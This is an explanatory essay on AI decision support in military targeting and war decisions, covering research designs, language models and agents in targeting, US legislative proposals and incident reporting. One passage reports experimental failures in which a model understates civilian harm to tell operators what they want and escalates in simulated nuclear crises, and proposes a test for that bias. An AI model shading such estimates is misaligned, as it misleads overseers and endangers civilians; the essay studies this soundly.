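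| A third factor shapes both | After a new government or a war, procedures and positions change within the same six months, and neither set of papers cites the other | One changes at least a year before the other, and the later papers cite the earlier change |

A memo with instructions for a delegate to oppose mandatory review because headquarters could not keep up would strongly support the practice account. Mere agreement between a state's procedures and its speeches would be less useful, because it would support all three explanations about equally.

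The Pentagon's rewrite of its directive on autonomous weapons is a convenient case to study because a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered it before the experts finished their report. Comparing drafts from before and after September would show whether the Geneva wording influenced the directive. Governments usually withhold such drafts, and their instructions to delegates, for decades. Until these are released, researchers would have to rely on interviews, contracts, budget papers and records from countries with generous freedom of information laws.

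### Advice about going to war

Leaders may also use decision support when deciding whether to fight at all. Erskine led a project on this question from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's defence department, and submitted an abridged version of its report to the UN Secretary-General. The researchers looked at four likely complications. Software might displace human judgement and so cause unintended escalation. Leaders might accept its output without question and stop using their own expertise. Its opacity could damage the legitimacy of a decision at home and abroad, and introducing it would alter chains of command.

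Erskine is most concerned about two effects on the norms that restrain states from starting wars. "Misplaced responsibility" is the illusion that a machine can take over part of a decision for which leaders remain responsible. "Predicted permissibility" occurs when a statistical output makes a difficult judgement about whether a war is justified look certain.

To illustrate the second risk, suppose one crisis in 50 leads to an attack, and a warning program detects 90 per cent of coming attacks but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other crises. In 500 crises there would be 10 attacks, 9 of them detected, and 49 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right 9 times in 58, or about 16 per cent of the time. A prime minister who hears that the program detects nine attacks in ten could easily think an alarm means a 90 per cent chance of attack.

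Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, also in Erskine's project, suggest that software might benefit leaders in a nuclear crisis by helping them see that an adversary is acting out of fear. Osoba warns that safeguards could weaken deterrence if slow oversight delays a state's decisions too much.

These are mostly arguments and forecasts, and the methods that suit targeting work less well for studying decisions to go to war. States make such decisions too rarely for anyone to calculate an error rate. If a state attacks first because a program predicted an attack, nobody may ever learn whether the prediction was right. The decision-makers also differ from those in targeting, since a cabinet or parliament has to justify the decision in public, under the law on when states may use force.

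Researchers could reasonably start with crisis simulations involving former ministers and senior officials. They could tell some groups that an assessment came from software and others that the same assessment came from intelligence staff, and also give half of the groups a rival assessment. They could count the alternatives each group considered, which bears on predicted permissibility, and ask participants afterwards who was responsible for the outcome, which bears on misplaced responsibility. Neil Renic, another member of the project, proposes using virtual reality to vary the speed of events and find the point at which people can no longer exercise control.

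Researchers can find some real cases in archives. In November 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which did not depend on the faulty computer, found nothing and stood down. A leader whose every briefing had passed through the same software would have no independent source to check.

### Language models and agents

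Armed forces have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in targeting. The best evidence is a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI. According to Just Security, the officer stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven through which American forces sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. However, "contributed to workflows" could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets.

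Language models make it harder to say what counts as a recommendation. Older programs produce a score or a box on a map. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which an analyst asks for ways to strike a target, learns that it is about to move, and asks again using only aircraft already in the area. The system offers a new plan with a bigger bomb and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The analyst has shaped the advice by choosing the questions, which a log of only the final plan would not show.

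Agents go further by carrying out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent might search the files, discard forty candidates and present three. The officer can reject all three but has not seen the forty that were discarded. Wood's idea of setting limits in advance may suit agents better than approving each output, since a commander could specify which sources an agent must consult and what it must never discard. Bode would probably answer that the agent's earlier choices still shape what the officer can consider.

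Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures seen in experiments that could plausibly occur in military use. A model may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Models in simulated nuclear crises have also tended to escalate under time pressure. It is uncertain how far such results apply to military use, because advising a careful staff is a different task from playing a president in a game.

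Researchers could test for the first failure without any soldiers. They would give a model the same target file a thousand times, half with a neutral request and half with a note that the commander is keen to strike, and compare its estimates of civilian deaths. In a second stage, they would show both sets of answers to officers and see whether the officers noticed any difference.

Results may go out of date quickly. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* set a goal of putting new models on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release. A study that takes two years would describe software nobody still uses. A fixed set of tests that anyone can rerun on each new model would stay useful longer than a finding about a single model.

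### Proposals to extend policy to decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that only makes recommendations. They want the directive to require one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. They also want people to review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, systems to keep readable logs, and lawyers to review the software the way they review new weapons.

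Reviewing every target repeatedly appears feasible even at the pace of the Iran war. Three ten-minute reviews for each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can find that many reviewers, though finding 63 good ones may be harder. The proposal's weak point is that it requires people to review "carefully", which, like "meaningful", is open to competing interpretations.

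Congress has considered similar changes. The House draft would have the Pentagon extend its policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would cover the systems used to plan strikes in Iran. The *HALO Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, mentions AI that recommends targets or courses of action, but only within autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. Whether the act would cover a program like Maven depends on how broadly one reads "semi-autonomous weapon".

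### Incident reports and the secrecy objection

Civil aviation learns from accidents and near misses partly because people have to report them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists incident reports, audits and change logs among the records for overseeing air traffic control software. The House draft would create a similar reporting programme for military AI. Staff would report events in which a system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The programme would have access to system logs, and the Pentagon could not punish anyone merely for reporting in good faith.

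The House passed a version of this on 22 July 2026, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026). The Senate committee proposed its own repository, which would include near misses. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text the two chambers had negotiated.

Other bills would put duties on suppliers. According to Senator Gillibrand's office, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act* (2026) would require the makers of the most advanced models to report security breaches within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven more days to tell Congress. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would also create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand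 its oversight*).

Incident reports would not show how long officers spend reviewing recommendations. An officer who approves a correct recommendation without reading it has caused no incident, and the House draft defines an incident by what the AI system did. If Maven accurately displayed an old file on the Minab school, officials could disagree about whether that was an incident. Jacobs's office describes the programme as covering risks from people and machines working together, which is broader than the definition suggests. Calculating an incident rate would also require a count of routine approvals.

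Armed forces will object that disclosure helps the enemy, and for some information they are right. An adversary who knew the confidence threshold, or which signs raise a person's score, could train fighters to keep their scores below the threshold. It is less clear how an enemy would benefit from learning, for example, that reviewers in a past war took a median of 11 minutes and rejected 6 per cent of targets.

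Several proposals separate the two kinds of information. The House draft requires an unclassified annual report, with a classified annex if necessary. Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would make the Pentagon publish its testing standards, including those for how well people and machines perform together, and keep them unclassified as far as practicable. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar who contributed to Erskine's report, suggests openness about reviews of AI errors, modelled on existing reviews of civilian casualties. Armed forces could also delay publication for some years, or let researchers with security clearance study the raw logs and release only totals.

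These answers do not remove another motive for secrecy, which is to protect people from embarrassment and prosecution. Officers may write less in a log if a court could read it. Protecting those who report honestly would help, but complete immunity would be wrong if the log recorded a war crime. The House draft protects people from reprisals based on the report alone, so investigators could still act on other evidence.

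The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to do the work, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The proposals would also apply only to American forces and their suppliers. Israel, Russia and China would not have to publish anything, although allies who want to share targeting software with the United States might have to agree on what to record.
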